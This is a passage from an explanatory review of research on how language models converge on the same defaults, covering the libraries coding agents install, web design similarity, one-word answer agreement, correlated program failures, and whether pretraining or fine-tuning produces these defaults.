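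All eight models used the same three libraries most often, NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which are standard tools for numerical work, data tables and charts. For up to 45% of tasks, depending on the model, a reply used NumPy although the reference solution did not. The reference solution is only one valid answer, so using NumPy in those tasks isn't necessarily a mistake. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, but they favoured similar libraries when the researchers loosened that instruction.

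Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. Twist and colleagues consider this a lack of diversity, because more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. But their own reference solutions used only 34, about as many as each model. How often the models used the most popular libraries is more striking than how few libraries they used.

Repetition was much stronger when the researchers sent one open-ended request many times. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for a database project, and every model used the library SQLAlchemy in 99 or 100 of its replies. For a deep learning project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, Mistral-7B always used Keras, and three other models always used TensorFlow.

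To test the choice of programming language, the researchers picked five projects they considered a poor fit for Python, such as a low-latency trading platform and a system-level application. Models still used Python most often, in 58% of cases. No reply used Rust, which is designed for speed and memory safety and would suit several of these projects. When models were asked directly to rank the best languages or libraries for a project, their rankings often poorly predicted what they used in code, so a model can keep using its default even when it would recommend something else.

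### What coding agents install

These choices matter more when a model makes them without asking. A coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands inside a project, can install its preferred tool before anyone has compared the alternatives. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) recorded the choices Anthropic's agent made on four small starter projects. For each of 20 kinds of tool, they phrased a request five ways without naming any product ("add user authentication", for example). They ran every prompt three times on each of three Claude models and identified a main choice in 2,073 of 2,430 replies.

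Their firm, Amplifying, sells private versions of this benchmark to companies that want agents to choose their products, so it benefits commercially if people believe that agents' defaults determine which tools succeed. The firm publishes its counts and describes its method in detail, but Claude Code extracted the choices from its own replies, which could introduce errors that favour some labels.

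In some categories, one tool accounted for nearly all the choices. GitHub Actions made up 152 of 162 choices (94%) for services that test and deploy code automatically, Stripe 64 of 70 for payments (91%), and shadcn/ui 64 of 71 for ready-made interface components (90%). Other categories had no clear default. For real-time updates, the most common answer was custom code, at only 21%. Overall, three runs of the same prompt all gave the same tool in 73% of cases.

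Amplifying later repeated the tests with a newer model, Fable 5, and published the results in July 2026 as *What Fable Actually Chooses*. GitHub Actions accounted for all 55 choices in its category, and Stripe for all 21 in its own. These samples are too small to rule out exceptions. If the choices were independent, 21 out of 21 would still be compatible with a true share of about 87%.

| Category | Three Claude models (February report) | Fable 5 (July report) |
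|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and deployment | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Caching (keeping results for reuse) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Feature flags (switches for features) | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

The fall for shadcn/ui shows how much the choice depends on the project. Fable 5 chose it every time for a site built with Next.js, a JavaScript framework, and chose its competitor Mantine every time for another JavaScript project. The pooled share of 52% for shadcn/ui therefore combines two projects with different defaults. The most common choice differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories.

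Some of these differences arise because the project changes which answers are valid, as a memory limit does for the Fibonacci function. To send email, Fable 5 used the service Resend in 86% of its choices for the Next.js project, and wrote its own code for a standard mail protocol in 60% of its choices for a Python project. According to Amplifying, this is because the usual hosting platform for Next.js can't keep the necessary connection open, while a Python server can. Other choices are almost forced, as when a project already built with the framework FastAPI continues to use it. Amplifying tested only one project of each type, so it can't separate the effect of the programming framework from that of the project's other features.

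Defaults can also change quickly between models. Ong and Vikati found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a database library for the Next.js project, it picked Prisma 79% of the time and the newer Drizzle 21%. Opus 4.6, a later model, picked Drizzle every time, so its default was both different and more consistent.

Custom code was the most common answer overall, making up 12% of choices in February and 21% of Fable 5's. The label could cover many different designs, but the programs under it were sometimes very similar. All 16 of Fable 5's custom caches stored results in memory for a limited time and came with a note naming Redis as the eventual replacement.

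The "custom code" label also complicates comparisons between companies' agents. According to Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex shared a top choice in 7 of 12 categories, but in six of those seven the shared choice was custom code. Two agents that both write their own rate limiter (code that restricts how often users can make requests) may write different ones. Some of the differences favoured products that the agents' makers own. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic acquired, in 63% of replies about JavaScript runtimes, while Codex chose it in 13%. Codex chose OpenAI's Statsig in 27% of replies about feature flags, and Claude Code never did. Amplifying notes that differences in training data or documentation could produce the same pattern.

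The counts show that the agents have strong defaults on these projects, but they can't show that the agents choose from a narrower range than developers would, because none of the three studies gave developers the same prompts. GitHub Actions and Stripe are popular with people too, and consistency is often useful in software.

### Websites and interfaces

Websites were becoming more alike long before language models built them. Goree and colleagues reported in 2021 that the distance between web layouts had fallen by more than 30% after 2007. They attributed this largely to shared libraries and frameworks such as Bootstrap, which supply ready-made buttons, menus and page grids. A model trained on the web has therefore learned from pages that had already grown alike.

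*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared interfaces from five tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt. The researchers wrote 24 tasks, ranging from a local business website to complex systems for several groups of users, and collected one interface per tool for each task, 120 in total. Their Design Homogeneity Index compares screenshots of these interfaces. It measures overall appearance with an embedding trained on interfaces, colour by the distance between the pages' colour distributions, and layout by the number of changes needed to turn one page's structure into another's.

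| Aspect | Most similar pair of tools | Least similar pair of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Overall appearance | Claude and v0, 0.119 | ChatGPT and Firebase, 0.151 |
| Layout | Bolt and Claude, 0.181 | Claude and ChatGPT, 0.211 |
| Colour | Claude and v0, 20.6 | Bolt and ChatGPT, 39.7 |

The numbers are average distances over the 24 tasks, so lower means more alike. Each row has its own scale. Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout and vary more in colour. Their main reason is that the distances between pairs of tools fall in a narrow range for appearance and layout, while in colour the least similar pair is almost twice as far apart as the most similar.

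A narrow range is weak evidence of convergence, however. It shows only that all pairs of tools were about equally alike. Five designers with completely different styles could produce the same pattern if each differed from the others by about the same amount. To establish convergence, the researchers would need a reference point, such as how much interfaces differ when different people design them for the same task, and they acknowledge that they have no human reference. They also told every tool to use plain web code without frameworks, which could make the results more alike, or less alike if the tools usually rely on the same framework. Each tool answered each task only once, so the data can't be used to measure how often a tool repeats itself.

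The tools also produced explanations that presented their layouts, colours and accessibility features as responses to the particular task, which may make a default harder to notice. Human evaluators checked the finished interfaces for the specific features described in the explanations and found about a quarter missing or incomplete.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, examine how a model's default becomes a finished website. Vibe coding means building software by describing it in ordinary language and letting a model write the code. The paper draws on a review of 63 academic and informal sources and trials of six tools to explain how convergence could happen, but it does not measure how similar the resulting sites were.

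A short request leaves most of the design open. Someone who asks for "a playful website appealing to children" hasn't specified the layout, fonts or navigation, so the model has to choose them. The user can change the finished page, but Shin and colleagues argue that people without design or coding experience will often keep the model's choices because the page looks professional and changing it takes effort.

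Their main example is a landing page for a Japanese retail chain. Japanese websites often contain a lot of information on one page, but the models produced minimalist designs with large empty areas and justified them as a Japanese cultural preference. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how an answer can refer to a specific context while the design doesn't reflect it. The researchers propose that tools pause before writing code and offer contrasting styles to choose from, which would make some of the model's hidden choices visible.

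### Product concepts and design fixation

*Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, an older paper by Ma, Grandi and colleagues, covers physical products and includes the human baseline that the interface study lacks. It used five design problems, including a travel exercise device, a milk frother and a machine that folds towels. For each problem, it compared 100 concepts that online workers had written for a 2019 study, before language models were widely available, with sets of 50 concepts from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The GPT-4 sets were generated with eight combinations of sampling settings and eight styles of prompt.

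The human concepts were more diverse on average than GPT-4's under every setting and prompt style. The basic prompt asked for five ideas, then repeatedly for "5 more". The earlier ideas stayed in the conversation, which should have made repetition easier to avoid than in separate requests.

The researchers found no consistent effect of temperature, but their test was limited. They varied temperature together with top-p, a setting that restricts each draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Setting either one to 0 leaves only the most likely token, regardless of the other, so five of the eight combinations allowed almost no randomness. The most varied set came from the default settings, a temperature of 1 with no top-p restriction.

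Prompts made more difference. Telling GPT-4 that it was a design expert did not help much, but adding that the expert was excellent at "far-fetched" ideas increased diversity considerably. Asking GPT-4 to expand each finished concept with more detail and reasoning produced the highest average diversity. Some of that diversity may be in the wording rather than the ideas, because the researchers measured it with text embeddings, and longer explanations of the same idea can differ more in wording. Differences in how the 100 people write could also contribute to the human advantage.

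Design researchers have long studied a comparable narrowing in people, called design fixation. Crilly and Cardoso (2017) define it as occurring when a designer's earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions unconsciously limit the range of designs they explore. A typical sign is that designers who have seen an example solution copy its features. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, extend the term to models. They list unbalanced training data and model architecture as technical causes, and poorly specified prompts as a human one. They had ten novice designers create office chairs with GPT-4o and the image generator Midjourney, then interviewed them about repetition in the results.

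The comparison with human fixation is useful, but it can confuse two different processes. A fixated designer is influenced by an example seen earlier in the task. When a model answers fifty separate requests, it produces each answer without the others in its context, so their similarity must come from the model itself or from the prompt they share. Human fixation is closer to what happens within one conversation, where an example or an earlier answer can influence what follows. Both processes could have affected GPT-4's lists of product concepts.

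Fixation can also pass from the model to the user. Shin and colleagues use the term for a person who settles on the first plausible design a tool offers and stops looking for others. Such a user may spend an hour asking for larger headings and warmer colours and still end up with the model's default layout.

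## Do different models share the same defaults?

Sending the same request to another company's model helps a user avoid the first model's default only if the second model has a different one. The largest test of whether models share defaults is *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 for their main experiments. More than 70 models answered each of these 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of the models.

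The researchers measured similarity by the cosine between embeddings. The average similarity among one model's replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two models' replies, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some replies matched word for word. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

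### The dispute over embeddings

Schaeffer and colleagues object that two replies to the same prompt have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. This is a serious problem for the comparison between models, because even the least similar pairs of models averaged 0.71. They accept that some real similarity remains. In one of the original experiments, pairs of replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. But each pair of replies to the same request came from a single model, so this excess is mainly evidence that individual models repeat themselves.

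Another of the original measurements does compare models. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 replies to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct answer, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues add that if replies carried no trace of the model that wrote them, the 50 would come from about 22 models. The measured figure of eight lies between these two, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for 25 independent human writers.

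The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the replies formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the 750 metaphors they collected, and 80.5% compared time to a river. Of 2,150 replies from 43 models in the original study, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. Jiang and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe two clusters, but these labels are better evidence of a shared default than the embeddings were.

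Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up about 48% of the replies that the labelling model could classify. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might favour that comparison too, but neither team has a human baseline to check this.

In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues are more cautious on the disputed points. They describe the two clusters as "visually prominent regions" of a two-dimensional plot and say their comparison with unrelated replies only gives a sense of the scale. They also present changes to training as one remedy among several. The similarity figures and the main conclusion are unchanged.

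### Counting exact answers

*The One-Word Census* avoids this dispute by matching single words exactly. A shared topic or style can't make two different answers look similar, and no one has to choose a similarity threshold. Parikh sent 96 prompts to 105 models, eight times each.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers. In the median category, the most common word made up 58%. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to agree on the alternative. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard. The most common answer averaged 64% among the 87 models from major labs and 56% among the other 18, so small and unusual models don't explain the agreement.

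Parikh compared the models' answers with published norms that record the first example people give of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's.

| Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
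| Orange, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| Doctor, for an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| United States, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The last row is an exception with a simple explanation: the people were American students, and most named their own country.

These shares count each model eight times and each person once, so they reflect both how often each model repeats itself and how often different models agree. Parikh therefore also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer got 75% of the models' votes, while 34% of people gave the top human answer. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This is strong evidence that models agree with each other more than people do, at least on simple categories. The human data are from around 2004, and the people were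 listing as many examples as they could, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap.

Naming a tree is a very different task from designing software. The best evidence that different models write similar code is that programs pooled from 24 models were less than half as diverse as human solutions to contest problems.

### Why would different models agree?

The simplest explanation is that companies train their models on much of the same public writing and code, so the models could learn the same preferences. But the models don't just pick the most common word. Of the answers they gave in each category, the default was the most frequent word in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models named it as a vegetable only 4 times in 828.

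Base models provide a better test. For each category, Parikh took about six of the most common answers from the 105 models and checked which one each open base model assigned the highest probability. That answer was the 105 models' shared default in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This is direct evidence that much of the agreement exists before post-training. Training text is the most likely source, although recent pretraining text can include writing by other models.

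Models could also agree because some learned from others' outputs. Jiang and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it. Parikh found a suggestive case in the open model Olmo 3.1 32B. The base version never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts at "Pick a word", but after supervised fine-tuning, the model gave that answer 14% of the time. The fine-tuning data include outputs from an artificial random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is only a correlation, and the word appears in just 395 of the 2.15 million training examples. A proper test would be to retrain the model without those examples.

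A third possible cause is similar post-training. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and the later V3.2 were built on the same pretraining run, but on average other models were only about a third as likely to give V3.2's answers as V3-0324's. Part of this gap arose because V3.2 sampled more widely, and the gap narrowed when Parikh requested a temperature of 0. So later training can make a model's answers more or less like those of other models. It is harder to say whether companies' post-training methods are similar enough to cause the agreement, because they publish so little about them.

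Finally, models might solve problems in similar ways. Hou and Tang tested this with puzzles on which pairs of models often share a default. They relabelled the possible values, which changed the order of the values but not the logic of the puzzles. Both models in a pair then moved to the same new solution on 64–75% of puzzles, compared with 22–27% by chance. Two models that had each memorised a favourite answer would not do this. Parikh's results also suggest that reasoning contributes to agreement. Of 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

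The evidence therefore most directly supports shared text and shared problem-solving methods as causes. These may not be separate causes, since models could have learned the methods from the text they share. The evidence for copying between models is much weaker.

### Are newer models more varied?

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave each model 200 different prompts on each of 155 topics. They split the replies into 70 million factual claims, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated an effective number of claims (order 1). To compare sources fairly, they reduced the samples so that each covered a similar share of the claims its source could produce.

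Newer models generally made more varied claims, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 had the highest score, an average of 2,621 per topic. But up to 40 web pages from a Google search on the same topic scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers could not fully adjust the search sample. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, says that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google. On these averages it is 15.7% less varied.)

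Letting models use search results increased variety, and larger models produced less variety than smaller ones. The variety score doesn't measure accuracy, so false claims can raise it. The comparison with search is also between one model and many authors.

These scores describe the variety within each model, so two models could both make more varied claims and still overlap just as much. Parikh measured agreement between models and found that later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more typical answers, while some recent Claude models gave less typical ones. There was no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones. There is little sign that newer models agree with each other less, even though each may repeat itself less.

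### Programs that fail together

Agreement between models is a problem when engineers use several programs to guard against errors in any one of them. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in 100 million, so a system that needs only one of them to work fails 10,000 times less often than a single program. If both programs fail on the same inputs, the system is no more reliable than one program alone.

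Programs that people write separately rarely fail independently. In a well-known 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-interception program, and many of the programs failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), testing 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

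Redundancy still reduced failures. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, but groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. About 68% of the possible groups had no failures.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from 14 models with older programs written by people on three contest problems. It calculated how many times less often a pair of programs fails than a single program, counting a pair as failing only if both programs fail. The table covers two of the problems, 3n+1, which is about the length of a number sequence, and Factovisors, which is about whether a factorial is divisible by a given number.

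| Problem and single-program failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 times | 3,345 times | 6,342 times | 10,000 times |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 times | 119 times | 407 times | 100,000 times |

Pairing a human program with an AI program worked best on both problems. Using different programming languages also helped. On 3n+1, pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java gave a much larger improvement than pairing AI programs at random. The exact figures are fragile because the researchers reached these low failure rates by discarding the less reliable programs, which left small pools where a single type of fault can determine the result.

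On the third problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, most human programs worked. But on 98 of the 99 test inputs, more than a fifth of the programs from commercial models failed. The researchers suspect that the models often got the required output format wrong. If so, programs with quite different algorithms could have failed on the same inputs, so shared failures don't necessarily mean that models share a default algorithm.

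Almeida and colleagues suggest that AI-written programs fail on the same inputs because the models learned from overlapping text, but they did not test this. Some inputs are harder than others, which is enough to make separately written programs fail together.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems to measure how much it helps to use different models. Programs that passed basic tests had an average reliability of 0.88 (1 would be perfect), and majority votes among five of them raised this to 0.91. Groups of five from at least two models achieved 44% of the gain expected if programs failed independently, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. The expected gain is calculated as if all test inputs were equally hard, so some of the shortfall would probably remain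 even if the models had nothing in common.

Mixing models does not always improve results, however. Groups of five programs from a single model had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups, perhaps because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the first tests. It also matters which models are combined, since failures overlapped much less between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash than between weaker models such as Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

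## Are defaults already learned in pretraining?

Base models often already favour the answers that finished models share, so a default might be the most common answer in the training text. That could explain which answer models give most often, but not why they give it so often. Oak is the first tree that 31% of people name, so a model that matched people's habits exactly would name it about a third of the time. Instead, oak makes up 95% of models' answers.

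### Why frequency is not enough

Pretraining pushes a model towards the proportions of its text, including the rare answers. It does this by minimising the log loss, the average of −log p̂ over the training text, where p̂ is the probability the model gives to each text. If p* is the true distribution of human text, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(p^* \,\|\, \hat p) = H(p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, \hat p).$$

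The first part is the entropy of human text, which training can't change. The second measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. If 40% of programmers solved a problem with recursion, a model that almost always predicted a loop would have a high loss whenever the text contained recursion.

Real models don't reach this optimum, but base models tend to produce text that is too varied. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four families of base models on Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming contests. The entropy of the models' own text was well above their log loss on human text, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Log loss on human text can't be lower than the entropy of that text, so the models' text was more varied than people's. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in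 Language Models* (2019) had already reported that entropy drifts upward in text generated by GPT-2.

Much of this extra entropy comes from errors. An unlikely word makes the following text less predictable, and the errors accumulate. A base model could therefore vary its wording a lot and still favour one algorithm. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) measured something closer to the choice of answer by having models review 742 books and comparing the results with readers' reviews on Goodreads. Average positivity was above 0.95 (out of 1) for 2.8% of books in the readers' reviews, 5.9% in those by the base version of Llama-2, and 82.1% in those by its chat version. The base model's reviews were somewhat more uniform than the readers' reviews, their likely source, but far closer to them than the chat model's were. The researchers also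 found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a narrower range of algorithms than people did. They could not test base models on this, because the open models they tried couldn't solve the problems.

Parikh tested the frequency explanation on the one-word answers. If models had chosen among those answers in proportion to how common the words are in general text, the shared default would have averaged 12% of answers, but it averaged 63%. Within a category, more common words tended to receive more answers (the average rank correlation was 0.30), but how common the default was did not predict its share. Word frequency is a crude measure because many uses of "oak", for example, are about furniture, while the relevant figure is how often writers give oak as an example of a tree. Fortier and colleagues also report that frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict convergence, but they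 describe that analysis as preliminary and give no figures.

### How a model can be narrower than its text

One possible reason is truncation, in which the sampling software excludes the least likely tokens before each draw. Suppose a single token determines which of the five Fibonacci programs a model writes, with probabilities of 80%, 12%, 5%, 2% and 1%. Setting top-p to 0.9 then leaves only the first two programs and raises the top program's probability from 80% to 87%.

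Truncation accounts for only part of the most common answer's lead. Fortier and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for metaphors on five topics. The most common image for each topic averaged 39% of answers with top-p at 0.9 and 30% without truncation.

The other possible reason is that the model always answers in the same context. Human text is varied partly because it comes from many kinds of authors and documents. If A is the answer and C is the context, then

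$$H(A) = H(A \mid C) + I(A; C).$$

The total variety of answers is the average variety within a context plus the information the context gives about the answer. Suppose ten equally large groups of programmers each have a different favourite algorithm, which they use 90% of the time, and divide the rest of their programs evenly among the other nine. Across all the groups, each algorithm has a 10% share. But a model that writes as a member of one group should use that group's favourite 90% of the time. It would then give almost everyone the same answer, even though it matched the training text perfectly.

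A model that predicts its training text perfectly only has to match that text's variety within each context. After post-training, a model answers nearly every request in the same context, as a helpful assistant. If text resembling an assistant's replies is less varied than text in general, the model's answers will also be less varied.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested whether a few assistant-like words are enough to narrow a base model's text. They measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices at each token:

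$$B = \exp\big(H/N\big),$$

where H is the entropy of a reply and N is its length in tokens. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each reply. Where its best guess for the next word had a low probability, a smaller instruction-tuned model supplied one word instead. Most of these substitutions came early in the reply, and the branching factor then fell quickly. The researchers suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards phrases such as "Sure", which lead into narrow paths that the base model already contains.

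However, the helper in this experiment was itself a post-trained model, and it took over where the base model was least certain, so it may have supplied part of the answer as well as an assistant's tone.

Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a reply gets longer, even in base models, whereas Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises. The results probably differ because Yang's team used a top-p of 0.9, which cuts off the least likely tokens, while Cao's team sampled from the full distribution.

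### Similarity after supervised fine-tuning

To find out when convergence appears, Fortier and colleagues compared versions of the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. They sampled 50 replies to each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and averaged the cosine similarity between replies to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
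|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that most of the convergence is present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. Nearly the same requests drew the most uniform replies at every stage, with rank correlations of 0.87–0.99 between consecutive stages.

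This conclusion fits OLMo better than Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline for replies with different ideas is about 0.7, so the smaller Tülu model's 0.706 after SFT is little evidence of convergence, but the increase of almost 0.1 after DPO is substantial. Cosines are also an imprecise measure of shared meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated how similar 90 pairs of replies were in meaning. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the cosine between whole replies and 0.61 with a method that matched replies sentence by sentence.

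The comparison also leaves out the base models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning created the convergence or brought out one that already existed.

### Teaching the format, then the answer

To separate these possibilities, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1 8B on data they chose. They used 950 general instruction examples and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". The metaphors taught the format, but none was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and the researchers left out images that might influence the results.

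They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic, and it often repeated the same images. Time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. Answers for hope varied more, with compass the most common. Changing the format to "Like [image], [topic] is" gave similar images but less repetition. Since the training examples didn't contain these pairings, the model most likely learned them in pretraining. A small complication is that Claude wrote the 30 examples, so the model could have learned some of Claude's style from them.

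Next, the researchers tested whether they could change which metaphors the model used most. They trained four versions of the model, each with one metaphor per topic added to its training data. For the first version, they added the metaphor that was already most common for each topic. For the second they added the second most common, and for the third the sixth most common. For the fourth, they added implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich.

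With one added training example, the most common images rose to 48–92% of answers. The sixth most common reached only 1–12%, and the food images did not become common answers. The test used the same request as the training example, "Write a metaphor about time", but the model trained on the sandwich metaphor still answered with a river 48% of the time.

These runs trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). When the researchers retrained all the model's weights, the food images again appeared in none of the answers, but the existing favourites became less common on all five topics, falling from an average of 43% to 26%. The photograph's share of nostalgia metaphors fell from 79% to 32%. So unusual examples may weaken a default even when the model never copies them. Fortier and colleagues suggest that more varied fine-tuning data might not directly solve the problem, but this result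 gives some reason to try it. The experiment needs repeating, because each figure comes from a single training run.

On the topic of time, one copy of a plausible metaphor in the training data was enough to produce convergence, while the implausible food metaphor required five to seven. The chosen version of the model had trained on the data 14 times, so one copy meant 14 exposures and five to seven copies meant 70–98. The training set had only about a thousand examples, far fewer than commercial sets, and the experiment can't show whether convergence depends on the number of copies or on their share of the data.

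### Convergence in base models

Fortier and colleagues also looked for convergence without any fine-tuning. They gave three base models the start of a metaphor and sampled 100 completions per topic under each of three conditions:

- **Plain completion:** "Here is a metaphor about time: time is".
- **Few-shot:** three familiar metaphors as examples, such as life as a journey, followed by "time is".
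- **Assistant:** the plain prompt with "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it.

Plain completions were the most varied. Llama, for example, compared time to a rubber band and to a worm. The assistant condition gave the most uniform answers in all three models. The table shows the most common image for each topic in the assistant condition, next to Llama's most common image after the researchers had taught it the metaphor format.

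| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B, base | OLMo 3 7B, base | Qwen3 8B, base | Llama after format training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% | River |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% | Photograph |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% | Shadow |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% | Map |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% | Compass |

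This is better evidence for the effect of an assistant-like context than the experiment with a helper model, because "Sure! Happy to help." contains no information about which image to choose. But time, the best-known example, is also the most extreme. The median share in the table is 34%, a clear preference but far from total repetition. The difference between conditions may also be partly an artefact, because plain completions often didn't follow the "[topic] is a [image]" pattern, which made it harder for the researchers' software to identify the image.

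The examples in the few-shot prompt also affected the output. In a further test on metaphors for time, 99% of completions compared time to a river or a thief when the prompt used one set of well-known metaphors. With less conventional examples, only 29% did, and the rest used 26 different images. Nature-themed examples led to more images from nature, such as mist and fog.

A base model therefore has several possible defaults, and the prompt affects which one appears. Fine-tuning can also change the default. On three of the five topics, Llama's favourite image after format training differed from the base model's favourite in the assistant condition.

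In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found a similar pattern in 15 tasks that asked for a random choice, such as a digit or a die roll. They started the model's reply with each of 100 phrases, some formal and some playful, and drew 2,000 valid answers after each. In the base models, the phrase strongly affected the answers. When asked for a digit, for example, a model might favour 7 after one phrase and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave almost the same distribution of answers whatever the phrase, and that distribution closely resembled one that the base model had produced after a particular phrase.

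The researchers describe this distribution as a seed around which the model's behaviour crystallises, but they found it by searching the 100 base distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned results. Some resemblance is likely with so many candidates, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the outcome. They also found no seed for more open tasks, including one-word metaphors about time.

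In Parikh's data, OLMo 3.1 32B ranked the shared default first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning raised the default's share of the probability among the leading candidates from 44% to 58%. In this model, pretraining had largely determined which answer ranked first, and fine-tuning increased its lead.

### Can fine-tuning introduce a default?

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. There is good evidence that it can reveal and amplify convergence, at least for metaphors, but the claim that it can't introduce convergence is too strong, because a few more copies of the food metaphor were enough to do so.

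It is also hard to distinguish amplifying an answer from introducing one, because an image that never appears in 100 samples could still have a probability of 2 or 3%. The experiments better support the claim that the more a base model already favours an answer, the fewer examples it takes to make that answer the default. Even this claim rests on five topics and a single model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers varied the number of copies for only one topic.

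Post-training still matters a lot. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the OLMo 3 base model was more varied than its post-trained versions, and that when the variety was lost depended on the training data. Parikh saw "Serendipity" in OLMo's answers only after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data may have introduced that default.

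The evidence is thinner for coding and design. Fortier and colleagues mention that models converged similarly when asked to name a sorting algorithm, but give no figures. Models also tend to favour the approaches that are popular among human programmers. This fits an origin in pretraining, but the evidence comes from finished models.

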